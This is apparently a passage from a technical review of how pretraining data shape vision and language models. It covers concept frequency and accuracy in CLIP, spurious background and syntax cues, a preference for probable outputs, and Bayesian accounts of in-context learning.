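In the LAION-400M column, accuracy rises by an average of 6.2 points each time the count grows tenfold, so b is about 6.2. If this trend is causal, a concept with 100 examples would need 1,000 to gain 6 points, 10,000 to gain 12 and 100,000 to gain 19. Each additional point would take about 45% more examples, which is 45 new pictures for a concept with 100 and 4,500 for one with 10,000. "Exponential data" in the title refers to this need to multiply the number of examples for each equal gain in accuracy.

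Frequency is not the only influence, however. For concepts with 1 to 10 recorded examples, the LAION-400M model scored 52.09% and the CC-12M model 25.59%. Both had seen very few pictures of these concepts, so the LAION model probably learned something useful from its many pictures of other things, although the search may also have missed more examples in the larger dataset.

Concepts with no recorded examples raise the same problem. Udandarao and colleagues left them out of their main plots because their search is imperfect, so a count of zero does not prove that a concept is absent. Including these concepts did not change the overall trend. The paper reports much lower accuracy on them, which is true for the smaller datasets. For LAION-400M, however, accuracy was about the same as on concepts with 1 to 10 examples, and slightly higher for the largest model (60.44% against 58.87%). Either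 the search missed pictures of these concepts, or the models inferred them from related ones. The counts fit both explanations, so the experiment does not show that CLIP fails on concepts it has never seen.

The relation between concept frequency and accuracy held in two experiments that tested other explanations. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test images, as in the 2023 pruning work, and trained a new model. Its accuracy fell substantially but still rose with concept frequency in the same way. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts. Neither experiment changed the frequency of one concept while holding everything else fixed, and rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. A rare bird species, for example, may look very much like several others.

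The problem is worse because more than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets, and mostly the same ones were rare in every dataset. Another general web crawl would therefore add mainly pictures of things that models already recognise well. The researchers built a test, *Let It Wag!*, from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.54% on ImageNet and 45.31% on this test.

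Larger models reduced the gap without new data. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion images, one with about 151 million parameters scored 66.55% on ImageNet and 41.79% on the rare concepts, a gap of 25 points. The largest, with 17 times as many parameters, scored 80.09% and 63.54%, a gap of 17 points. Both models drew on a dataset with the same concept frequencies, so the number of examples a model needs for a given accuracy seems to depend on the model too, and the slope in the formula is not a fixed property of the data.

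### Term and fact frequency in language models

If a language model's pretraining text is public, researchers can count how often a term or a fact occurs in it. Kandpal and colleagues related such counts to accuracy in question answering, and Razeghi and colleagues did so for numerical reasoning. Udandarao and colleagues present their results as the counterpart for images and plot them similarly, averaging performance over groups of concepts that occur about equally often.

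An effect of frequency means something different for recalling facts than for applying rules. A model can't work out where an obscure painter was born from a general rule, so it has to have seen the fact or something that implies it. A low score on rare facts therefore mostly reflects a gap in coverage. Multiplication, however, follows the same rule for every pair of numbers. If a model multiplies 24 by 7 more reliably than 83 by 7 only because 24 is more common in text, it has not fully learned the rule, and its accuracy on common numbers overstates how well it generalises. Such comparisons need care, because common numbers are often small and therefore easier to multiply.

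As with images, close resemblance between training and test data is not a complete explanation. Yauney, Reif and Mimno argue this for language models in *Data Similarity Is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023). McCoy and colleagues found that language models are more reliable when the task or the correct output is probable given their pretraining data. A model may therefore fail on a question made of common words because the right answer is unusual text.

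## Which preferences and false cues does pretraining leave in a model?

Pretraining leaves a model with some false cues, such as a link between water and particular birds, and with more general preferences, such as favoring answers that are common in text. Both matter most where the task data don't determine the answer. For a fine-tuned model, this happens mainly on inputs unlike its task data.

### Extrapolation and biased task data

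In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) conclude that pretraining helps with one cause of failure under shift, the need to extrapolate, but does not correct another, bias in the task data. A classifier trained on daytime photographs may fail at night because it has to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data. A classifier can also fail on familiar kinds of input because its training data were biased. If 90% of the cats in the data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model has seen some indoor dogs, but if it relies on the setting it will call an indoor dog a cat.

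Their argument uses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The label y is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and training looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−y · wᵀx))

Training starts from weights w_init, which are either random or the result of pretraining. Each step with step size η changes the weights by

change in w = η · Σ y · x / (1 + exp(y · wᵀx))

As in Kumar and colleagues' linear model, training changes nothing along directions that are absent from the training inputs. Let W be the space of directions that do occur in them. If the loss has a minimum, training ends at

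ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W)

Here w* depends only on the training data, so pretraining cannot affect predictions for inputs inside W. Pretraining fully determines how the model treats directions outside W.

Suppose each picture gives the classifier three numbers:

- x₁ is 1 if the animal's shape looks like a cat's and −1 if it looks like a dog's. It is right 75% of the time.
- x₂ is 1 indoors and −1 outdoors. It matches the label 90% of the time.
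- x₃ is 0 by day and 1 at night.

If the two animals are equally common and the errors of x₁ and x₂ are independent, the best weights are ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 for shape and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for setting. Training reaches these values from any starting point. With or without pretraining, the model then gives a dog indoors by day a score of −1.1 + 2.2 = 1.1 and labels it "cat".

The training pictures all come from daytime, so the weight w₃ keeps its initial value. A picture of a dog outdoors at night scores −1.1 − 2.2 + w₃. If pretraining has set w₃ to 0, the score is −3.3 and the model correctly answers "dog". If random initialization has set w₃ to 5, the score is 1.7 and the model answers "cat".

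The theorem excludes data that a linear rule can classify perfectly, because the loss then has no minimum. This excludes the sixteen film and restaurant reviews, but the formula for a single step still applies to them. Topic and sentiment always agree in those reviews, so no training input varies in the direction in which they disagree. Training therefore cannot change the weights in that direction, and the initial weights determine how the classifier labels a positive restaurant review. In this simple model, the training data determine whether the classifier uses topic or sentiment when the two are strongly but imperfectly correlated, but pretraining determines it when the correlation is perfect.

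### Tests with neural networks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP and another pretrained model, AugReg, with four artificial changes to ImageNet. Two of these shifts put nothing new in the test images:

- In the training data, half the images had a colour tint specific to their class, and the rest had random tints. All the test images had random tints.
- Half the classes supplied 20% of the training images and 80% of the test images.

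The other two shifts introduced something new, since the test images had tints absent from training or were upside down. On the first two shifts, the fine-tuned models had almost no effective robustness relative to the same network trained from scratch, but on these two they had a substantial amount. Kumar and colleagues proposed training the output layer before the rest of the network to remedy feature distortion, but this did not help when the problem was a biased dataset.

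Pretraining did bring some robustness in one case, when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. So few images had random tints that they were almost new to the model, and pretraining may have helped it learn from them. Tu and colleagues had earlier given a similar explanation for language models, which can generalise from a few examples that contradict a false cue.

Natural shifts showed a similar difference. None of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and had learned from 2 billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet Sketch, some had a large advantage. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet pictures from those in the shifted datasets, and used it to separate the sketches and renditions that looked like ImageNet pictures from those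 that did not. The advantage was much larger on pictures that did not look like ImageNet, even after an adjustment for difficulty. The comparison for sketches is imprecise because only 162 of about 50,900 looked enough like ImageNet pictures.

If pretraining enables a model to extrapolate, a small fine-tuning dataset may be enough, provided it has no false cues. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A classifier can predict hair colour fairly well from gender, but if it does so it will fail on blond men. The researchers therefore divided the photographs into blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men, and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst.

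CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned it on only 64 pictures, half photographs of women and half copies edited to change the hair to the other class. Every other feature, such as age or hairstyle, was equally common in both classes and so could not serve as a cue. This model had high overall accuracy and was much more robust than the one fine-tuned on the full dataset. Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures also avoided the false cue, but they were considerably less accurate, even with many more examples. Although the 64 pictures contained no men, the pretrained model generalised better from women to men than the networks trained from scratch.

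Pretraining can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a study by Salman and colleagues of a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The model was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not, so the sensitivity came from pretraining and survived fine-tuning.

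### Does zero-shot CLIP rely on backgrounds?

Zero-shot CLIP has no biased task data, so a false cue has to come from its pretraining or from the wording of the class names. Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out birds onto pictures of land or water, is a common test for such cues. The user wants to know whether the bird is a waterbird, such as an albatross, or a landbird. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model that they trained on 12 million captioned images, and their own variant, CLIPpy. The table gives accuracy in percent:

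| Model | Waterbirds over water | Waterbirds over land | Landbirds over land | Landbirds over water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3 | 70.1 | 99.1 | 90.5 |
| CLIP, 12 million images | 80.2 | 48.1 | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| CLIPpy, the same 12 million images | 76.9 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 80.0 |

The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP fell by 18.2 points on waterbirds and 8.6 on landbirds when the background did not match the bird's habitat, perhaps because most captioned web pictures of albatrosses show them near the sea.

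CLIPpy learned from the same captions as the model in the second row but lost only 2 to 4 points. It differs in two ways. Its encoders start from networks that were already pretrained separately, and it summarises a picture by taking the largest value of each feature over all locations, which helps it separate the bird from the scenery. The training data therefore do not fully determine how much a model relies on backgrounds.

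However, the figures depend on the test method. Ranasinghe and colleagues classified each image location separately and ignored those that the model labelled as background. This suits CLIPpy, which they designed to recognise where objects are. They also report that the results vary substantially with the class descriptions in the prompt, so different wording may produce a larger or smaller gap.

CounterAnimal uses real photographs instead of pasted birds. It covers 45 of ImageNet's animal classes, with pictures from the wildlife website iNaturalist. The "common" set shows animals against typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and the "counter" set shows them against less typical ones, such as polar bears on dirt. A large CLIP model scored 15.0 points lower on the counter set, as Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*

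Real photographs differ in more than their backgrounds, so Rubinstein and colleagues checked how much of the gap the background causes. They used a segmentation model, which finds the outline of each object, to cut out the animal, then placed it on plain grey and enlarged it. The gap fell to 8.5 points, but it should have disappeared if the background were the only cause. They conclude that the counter pictures are harder regardless of background, by roughly 8 to 10 points.

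The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as an extra input. This is a weaker test because AlphaCLIP still receives the background. The grey-background result suggests that the scenery causes at most about 6.5 of the original 15 points, and possibly less, because enlarging the animal could have helped more in the counter set if the animals there were smaller.

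In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) raise the related objection that CounterAnimal relies on CLIP's own accuracy to divide pictures into easy and hard sets, so a low score on the hard set is not enough to explain the errors. To find the cause, they grouped the patches of each picture into regions and blocked CLIP's access to one region at a time. They treated the regions whose removal most reduced the match with the predicted class as the source of the prediction.

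A mid-sized CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute only 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors to the background. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This count probably understates the role of backgrounds, because a typical background can also produce correct answers. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water in the picture. If the same bird stood on dry land, CLIP would have to rely on its shape and might confuse it with a similar species. The method would then count the error as a confusion between birds, although the missing water caused it. Rubinstein and colleagues' comparison captures this effect, which may be why it gives backgrounds a larger share.

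Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, COVAR, that changes the background while keeping the object. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as beaches and kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others, so the average is a poor guide to the drop for a particular object. Edited pictures can contain visible flaws, which may account for part of the drop.

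Despite these errors, CLIP may still rely less on false cues than a classifier trained for the task. *From What to How* (2025) identified over 220 failure cases in CLIP models by looking for internal features that contributed more than expected to confident predictions. CLIP was more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers were. It did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with images containing text. Larger CLIP models made fewer errors of both kinds, and more detailed prompts helped most with images containing text.

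Background cues help a model recognize an animal when the picture is blurred or the animal is partly hidden, as long as the animal is in its usual surroundings. But they mislead the model when a user needs to find animals in unusual places, for example to track a species moving into new areas.

### False cues in models that answer questions about pictures

Later vision-language models answer free-form questions, so nobody can list in advance which cues might mislead them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from actual errors:

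1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o and then human annotators looked for errors that a false cue could explain, which left 194.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. The right answer was the same in both sets.
4. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate when the cue was present.

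The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains 124 patterns. In one example, an umbrella can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy although sunlight is visible. In another, a model says that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows the accuracy of five of them in percent:

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
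|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.32 | 47.02 | 82.74 |
| o3 | 29.03 | 50.00 | 85.48 |
| o4-mini | 33.06 | 51.45 | 82.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42 | 37.42 | 78.79 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.90 | 42.58 | 73.06 |
| Random guessing | 40.70 | 40.70 | 40.70 |

Every model did worse than random guessing on the original pictures, and the best scored 37.90%. This is partly because the original questions are ones GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so its low score is expected, and other models may find the same questions hard. The generated pictures are a fairer test, although the 30-point rule also selected them for difficulty. The scores show that models from different companies share many false cues, but they don't measure how often these cues mislead the models in normal use. The 124 confirmed cases make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, and the strict checks probably missed others.

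Prompting GPT-4o to first describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.13% to 41.94%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 2 points.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect but also did more harm. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, on generated pictures for some of the patterns and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the original pictures rose from 35.20% to 78.40%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.20% to 67.20%. They think that the model learned to attend more to the whole scene, and that part of its normal accuracy had come from shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the model simply learned to avoid the tempting answer, which was always wrong in this training data. That would also lower its accuracy on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer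 is often right, as when an umbrella suggests rain.

### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

Language models can learn false cues from grammar. If questions about geography often share a sentence pattern in the training data, a model may treat that pattern as a sign of geography. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), defining a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. They trained OLMo-2 models on artificial data in which sentence patterns correlated with subject areas. The models were less accurate when a question about one subject had the sentence pattern of another.

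In an extreme case, a model can answer "France" to a meaningless string of words with the same pattern as a question about where Paris is. Signs of the effect also appeared in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The training experiment used instruction data, so such cues can also enter a model after pretraining.

Sentence patterns can help a model interpret a short or badly spelled question, because the pattern often indicates what the user wants. But they mislead the model when a user phrases a request in a way that is more common in another field.

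### A preference for probable answers

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting likely text, so the model can favor likely text even when its data contains no errors or accidents, and even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that language models are more reliable when the correct output is probable. One of their tasks is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. "Gur png fng ba gur zng" stands for "The cat sat on the mat", and changing the last word to "ong" changes "mat" to "bat". The same rule decodes both sentences, so a program that follows it makes no errors on either.

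A model that decodes imperfectly has to combine uncertain evidence from the letters with its expectations about English:

p(text | cipher) ∝ p(cipher | text) · p(text)

Suppose the letters "ong" favour "bat" over "mat" by 9 to 1, but "mat" is 20 times as likely as "bat" to end this sentence. The odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of "mat", so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 69%. If the model decoded perfectly, p(cipher | text) would be 0 for "mat", and its expectation about how the sentence ends would have no effect. The preference therefore matters most where the model applies the rule least reliably. McCoy and colleagues add that it is remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word can decode rot-13 at all.

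In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable text, and it needed fewer reasoning steps in those cases.

The same preference helps a model read a damaged scan or a message full of typing errors, where the likely word is usually right. It does harm when a user needs an exact copy of unusual text, such as a misspelled name in a legal document.

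### Simple statistics and grammatical structure

A network also learns some regularities earlier than others. Belrose, Pope and colleagues, in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), found that language models first match how often single words (or parts of words) occur, then how often pairs occur, and only later learn patterns that involve longer contexts. Early in training, a model might predict "York" after "New" without using the rest of the sentence.

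This order helps explain why false cues are easy to acquire. The word "restaurant" is a simpler signal than the tone of a whole review, particularly one with a phrase such as "not bad at all". If the simple signal already predicts the label, the remaining error is small, so training does little to teach the model the more complex rule. A preference for simple rules still helps when examples are few and the true rule is simple, and further training on varied text can replace a simple rule with a better one.

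Grammar provides a controlled test of which rule a model ends up with. To turn "The cook has left" into a question, one moves "has" to the front. Two rules fit this example:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause.

The two rules turn "The cook who is tired has left" into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives "Has the cook who is tired left?", while the linear rule gives "Is the cook who tired has left?", which is ungrammatical. A network trained only on short sentences has no evidence favouring either rule, just as the sixteen reviews favour neither topic nor sentiment.

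Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis studied this choice in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) by varying the training data of transformers. Sentences with a clause inside the subject, such as "who is tired" above, made the networks more likely to learn the hierarchical rule. To predict that "has" rather than "have" follows "tired", a network must connect the verb with "cook" across the clause. Without enough such sentences, networks tended to learn the linear rule. With intermediate mixtures, training was unstable, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights could learn different rules.

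The composition of the training data can explain why one network preferred grammatical structure and another preferred word order, at least for small networks and a few rules of English. The design of the network cannot explain the difference, because it was the same throughout. A preference for grammatical structure helps with long sentences and with questions about who did what, but it could interfere with tasks that depend on position, such as finding the third word of every line in a coded message.

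## How do examples in a prompt select a task?

Demonstrations can strengthen or overturn the preferences a model acquired in pretraining. An influential explanation treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which pretraining gives each possible task an initial weight and each demonstration shifts weight towards the tasks that predict it well. This explanation accounts for several experimental results, but language models only approximate Bayesian inference.

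### Task prior and likelihood

For a query x, the Bayesian account uses the same kind of mixture as the explanation of forgetting above:

p(y | x, prompt) = Σ_h p(y | x, h) · p(h | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each task h after the demonstrations (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n):

p(h | prompt) ∝ π(h) · p(y_1 | x_1, h) · … · p(y_n | x_n, h)

Pretraining supplies the task prior π(h). The other factors depend on the demonstrations, and their product is the likelihood. Pretraining also affects how well the model performs each task, so the model may identify the right task and still answer badly.

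If a model's pretraining documents come from many different processes, the formula gives the best possible prediction of how a text continues, so training on prediction pushes the model's predictions towards the formula's. The model does not need to contain a list of tasks for this to happen.

In the sixteen film and restaurant reviews, topic and sentiment always agree. Suppose that pretraining has made the sentiment task 19 times as probable as the topic task, that other tasks can be ignored, and that any label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each of the sixteen labels then has a probability of 0.9 under both tasks. These factors cancel, so the odds stay at 19:1 for sentiment, and a thousand more such reviews would not change them. As with the linear classifier above, the data never separate the two rules, so the preference between them comes from pretraining.

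Now the user adds a glowing restaurant review with the label 0. This label has a probability of 0.9 under the topic task and 0.1 under the sentiment task, so it multiplies the odds of the topic task by 9. The table shows the effect of adding more such reviews. The query is another glowing restaurant review, whose correct label is 1 under the sentiment task and 0 under the topic task.

| Added reviews | Odds, topic : sentiment | Probability of the topic task | Probability of answering 1 |
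|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 19 | 5% | 86% |
| 1 | 9 : 19 | 32% | 64% |
| 2 | 81 : 19 | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 729 : 19 | 97% | 12% |

Two informative reviews outweigh any number of ambiguous ones, but the number needed depends on the assumed share of wrong labels. If 1% of labels were wrong, one added review would be enough, because it would multiply the odds by 99. If 40% were wrong, each review would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the user would need eight.

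The ambiguous reviews still provide evidence against other tasks, such as a reversed sentiment rule, whose odds each review divides by 9. The order of the demonstrations should not matter, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors. This prediction later became the basis for the main objection to the account.

### When demonstrations outweigh an unnatural format

The worked example uses only the labels as evidence and leaves out how unusual a prompt looks compared with ordinary text. Xie and colleagues included the inputs and the format in a mathematical model of pretraining. In their model, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves through a chain of unobserved states and produces one token (a word or part of a word) in each. In a biography, the states might be name, nationality and occupation. Each document has a single "concept" θ, which sets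 the probabilities of moving between states. To predict later tokens well, a language model has to infer θ from earlier ones.

A prompt in this model consists of n examples of k tokens each, all from one concept θ*, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. The transitions within an example follow the concept, but the jumps between examples may be very improbable, and they can count as evidence for a wrong concept. As n grows, the weight of another concept θ relative to θ* changes as

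weight(θ) / weight(θ*) = p(θ) / p(θ*) · exp(n · r_n(θ))

Here r_n(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If it settles at a negative value, the weight of θ shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens if

KL_1(θ* ‖ θ) + … + KL_k(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up how strongly each of the k tokens in an example distinguishes θ* from θ. The right side is an upper bound on how misleading the start of an example and the delimiter can be. Suppose each token contributes 0.3 and the two error terms add up to 2. Examples with 5 tokens contribute 1.5, which is too little for the guarantee to hold. Examples with 10 tokens contribute 3, which exceeds the error terms by 1 per example, so ten examples reduce the odds of the wrong concept by a factor of roughly e^10, or 22,000.

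When the condition holds for every wrong concept, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. When the condition fails for some concept, that concept must make similar predictions to θ*, so confusing the two adds limited error. Under further assumptions, this error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each example. Longer examples help in both cases because the inputs and the labels both provide information about the task.

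The proof assumes that the language model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues trained small ones on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts, with about 10 million tokens in total. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of 10 tokens each, a 4-layer transformer (the design behind most current language models) answered 60% of the queries correctly. Accuracy was 81% with 12 layers and 85% with 16, although those two networks predicted unseen pretraining text equally well. An older design, the LSTM, reached 96% with fewer parameters, perhaps because it resembles a hidden Markov model.

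In-context learning failed in three variants of the experiment:

- The pretraining documents all came from one concept, so there was nothing to infer.
- The pretraining documents had random transitions. The network saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, but no concept connected them.
- The prompts came from concepts that were absent from pretraining.

The last result is consistent with a model that selects among tasks it already knows, but in other experiments, models did better on new tasks when pretraining included many tasks.

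Other results are harder to reconcile with ideal inference. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Even ideal inference would depend somewhat on order here, because the unobserved state carries over from one example to the next, but a small transformer probably also approximates ideal inference poorly. In some settings, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar format is distracting at first.

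Chiang and Yogatama object that a hidden Markov model is too simple a description of language, and that pretraining text is unlikely to cover every meaning a user might intend. The experiments show that next-token prediction can produce task selection, but not that large models acquired the ability this way.

### Why a simpler rule can win

Bayesian inference can favour a simple rule over a flexible one even if both have equal prior probability. Consider two hypotheses about a coin. Under the simple one, the coin is fair. Under the flexible one, the probability of heads can take any value, all equally likely beforehand. Suppose ten tosses give five heads. The flexible hypothesis fits best when the probability of heads is one half, and it then fits exactly as well as the simple one.

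But the Bayesian comparison uses the marginal likelihood, which averages the fit over all settings. The fair coin gives this sequence a probability of 1/1,024, while the flexible hypothesis gives it 1/2,772 because many of its settings, such as a 90% chance of heads, predict it badly. The data therefore favour the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. With eight heads, the flexible hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of 1/495 and is favoured by about 2 to 1.

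Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers show this preference. They trained them on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the last s symbols. The number s is the order of the chain. A chain of order 3 can imitate one of order 1 by ignoring the two older symbols, so the higher order always fits at least as well. For a long sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V symbols, the log marginal likelihood of order s is approximately

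ln p(sequence | s) ≈ best fit − ½ · V^s · (V − 1) · ln T

The subtracted penalty grows with the number of free probabilities in the hypothesis. With two symbols, order 1 has two and order 2 has four. If both orders fit a sequence of 200 symbols equally well, order 1 is favored by 200 to 1. If each symbol depends on the two before it, order 2's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T, while its penalty grows only with ln T, so order 2 is favored once the sequence is long enough.

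The trained transformers behaved much like this. After training on a mixture of orders 1 and 3, a transformer received sequences from new chains. Its predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the latest symbol in sequences of order 1, and the last three symbols in sequences of order 3. Training on a mixture of orders 1 and 2 gave the corresponding result.

A test with linear regression is closer to the problem of the sixteen reviews, because both hypotheses can fit the demonstrations perfectly. In half of the training tasks, all the input features affected the output, and in the rest only the first half did. With ten features and seven demonstrations, a rule with five weights and one with ten can both match all seven outputs, but they give different answers to a new query. When the demonstrations came from a five-weight rule, the transformer's answers were much closer to those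 of the five-weight solution.

This preference came from the mixture of training tasks. A transformer trained only on chains of order 3 did not switch to the simpler statistics on order-1 sequences, and the regression test gave a similar result. A transformer trained on orders 1 and 3 also did not settle clearly on the right statistics for order 2. Deora and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that transformers select the simplest adequate category among those in their training data, not that they have a built-in, general preference for simplicity.

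They also tested GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, on strings of five to seven bits (zeros and ones). The simple rule copies the first bit, and the complex rule gives the majority value of three chosen bits. When both rules fitted the examples, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple rule on queries where they disagreed. When only the complex rule fitted, its answers agreed more with that rule.

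This is weak evidence about large models. The test used one pair of rules and 50 prompts per setting, and the simple rule always used the first bit, so GPT-4 may favour the first position. In the other half of the test, the examples and queries included only strings on which the majority differed from the first bit. Because there are only two possible answers, reversing the first bit gives the majority answer every time, so GPT-4 could have scored well without finding the majority rule.

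Simplicity also doesn't settle most practical ambiguities. Sentiment and topic are both simple to state, and neither has an obvious number of adjustable settings, so we have to measure directly which one a model such as GPT-3 is more likely to use.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Mao and colleagues distinguish skill recognition, in which the prompt selects a rule the model acquired in pretraining, from skill learning, in which the model acquires a new rule from the demonstrations. Researchers change the labels in the demonstrations to tell the two apart. If a model classifies reviews correctly after seeing correct labels, it may have learned from the labels, or it may have recognised sentiment classification from the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative".

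In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, this barely reduced the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that inputs can reveal the task.

The models may still have used the labels, because accuracy depends only on which answer is most probable. Suppose a Bayesian model sees sixteen reviews with random labels, eight of which happen to match the sentiment. These labels are about 3,500 times as probable if they are random as they are if they follow sentiment with 10% noise. If the model initially gave the sentiment task 1,000 times the probability of random labelling, it now favours random labelling by 3.5 to 1. But random labelling makes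 both answers equally probable, so the remaining probability on sentiment still decides the answer. The model's probability for the correct answer falls from 90% to 59%, but its accuracy does not change.

Yoo and colleagues re-examined the role of correct labels in 2022 and found that their effect varied with the experimental set-up, including the model's size and the wording of the prompt. Mao and colleagues warn that such differences can lead to conflicting conclusions.

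Reversed labels are a stronger test because the model has to contradict its pretraining to follow the prompt. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reported that small language models largely ignored reversed labels and kept answering according to the labels' usual meanings, while large ones could follow the reversed rule. Large models also did better when the labels were words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning made models better at using unrelated labels, but it increased their reliance on usual meanings even more.

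The Bayesian account can describe this result, but only with strong assumptions about small models. With 10% label noise, each reversed label multiplies the odds for the reversed rule by 9. Even if the usual rule is initially a million times as probable, seven demonstrations make the reversed rule more probable. A model that still follows the usual rule after sixteen would need prior odds above 10^15 to 1 in its favor. Alternatively, the noise rate implicit in the model's predictions might be much higher than 10%, or the model might identify the reversed task but fail to perform it. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these explanations.

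In 2023, Pan and colleagues tried to separate recognition from learning in models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. They used random labels to measure recognition and abstract symbols as labels to measure learning. Recognition gave useful accuracy but improved little with larger models or more demonstrations, while learning improved with both. These results agree with Wei and colleagues' comparison of small and large models. None of these experiments included models released after 2023.

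Small models can learn some new uses of words from a prompt. Chiang and Yogatama found that the 2019 model GPT-2 Large performed comparably on real classification tasks when pronouns replaced the usual class labels. Pronouns have no fixed link to sentiment, but their referents change constantly in ordinary text, so pretraining gives the model practice in linking them to new things. Connecting "she" with praise may therefore be much easier than connecting "negative" with praise. Whether the model is recognising a task or learning one depends on what counts as a new task.

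### The martingale objection

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayesian inference that does not depend on knowing the model's prior. It applies when data are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as with the tosses of a coin. If a model generates further data itself, it learns nothing new about the coin. Its average prediction after doing so should therefore equal its prediction beforehand. This is the martingale property:

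p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) for every k ≥ 1

For example, suppose a Bayesian learner initially regards every bias of a coin as equally likely and then sees 30 heads in 50 tosses. Its probability of heads on the next toss is 31/52. If it imagines a head, the probability rises to 32/53, and if it imagines a tail, the probability falls to 31/53. The average is

31/52 · 32/53 + 21/52 · 31/53 = 31/52

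A model that fails this test systematically changes its predictions as it reads its own output. Falck and colleagues call this introspective hallucination and illustrate the danger with a clinical trial. Suppose a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. Without exchangeability, the company's conclusion could depend on which patient's result the model fills in first.

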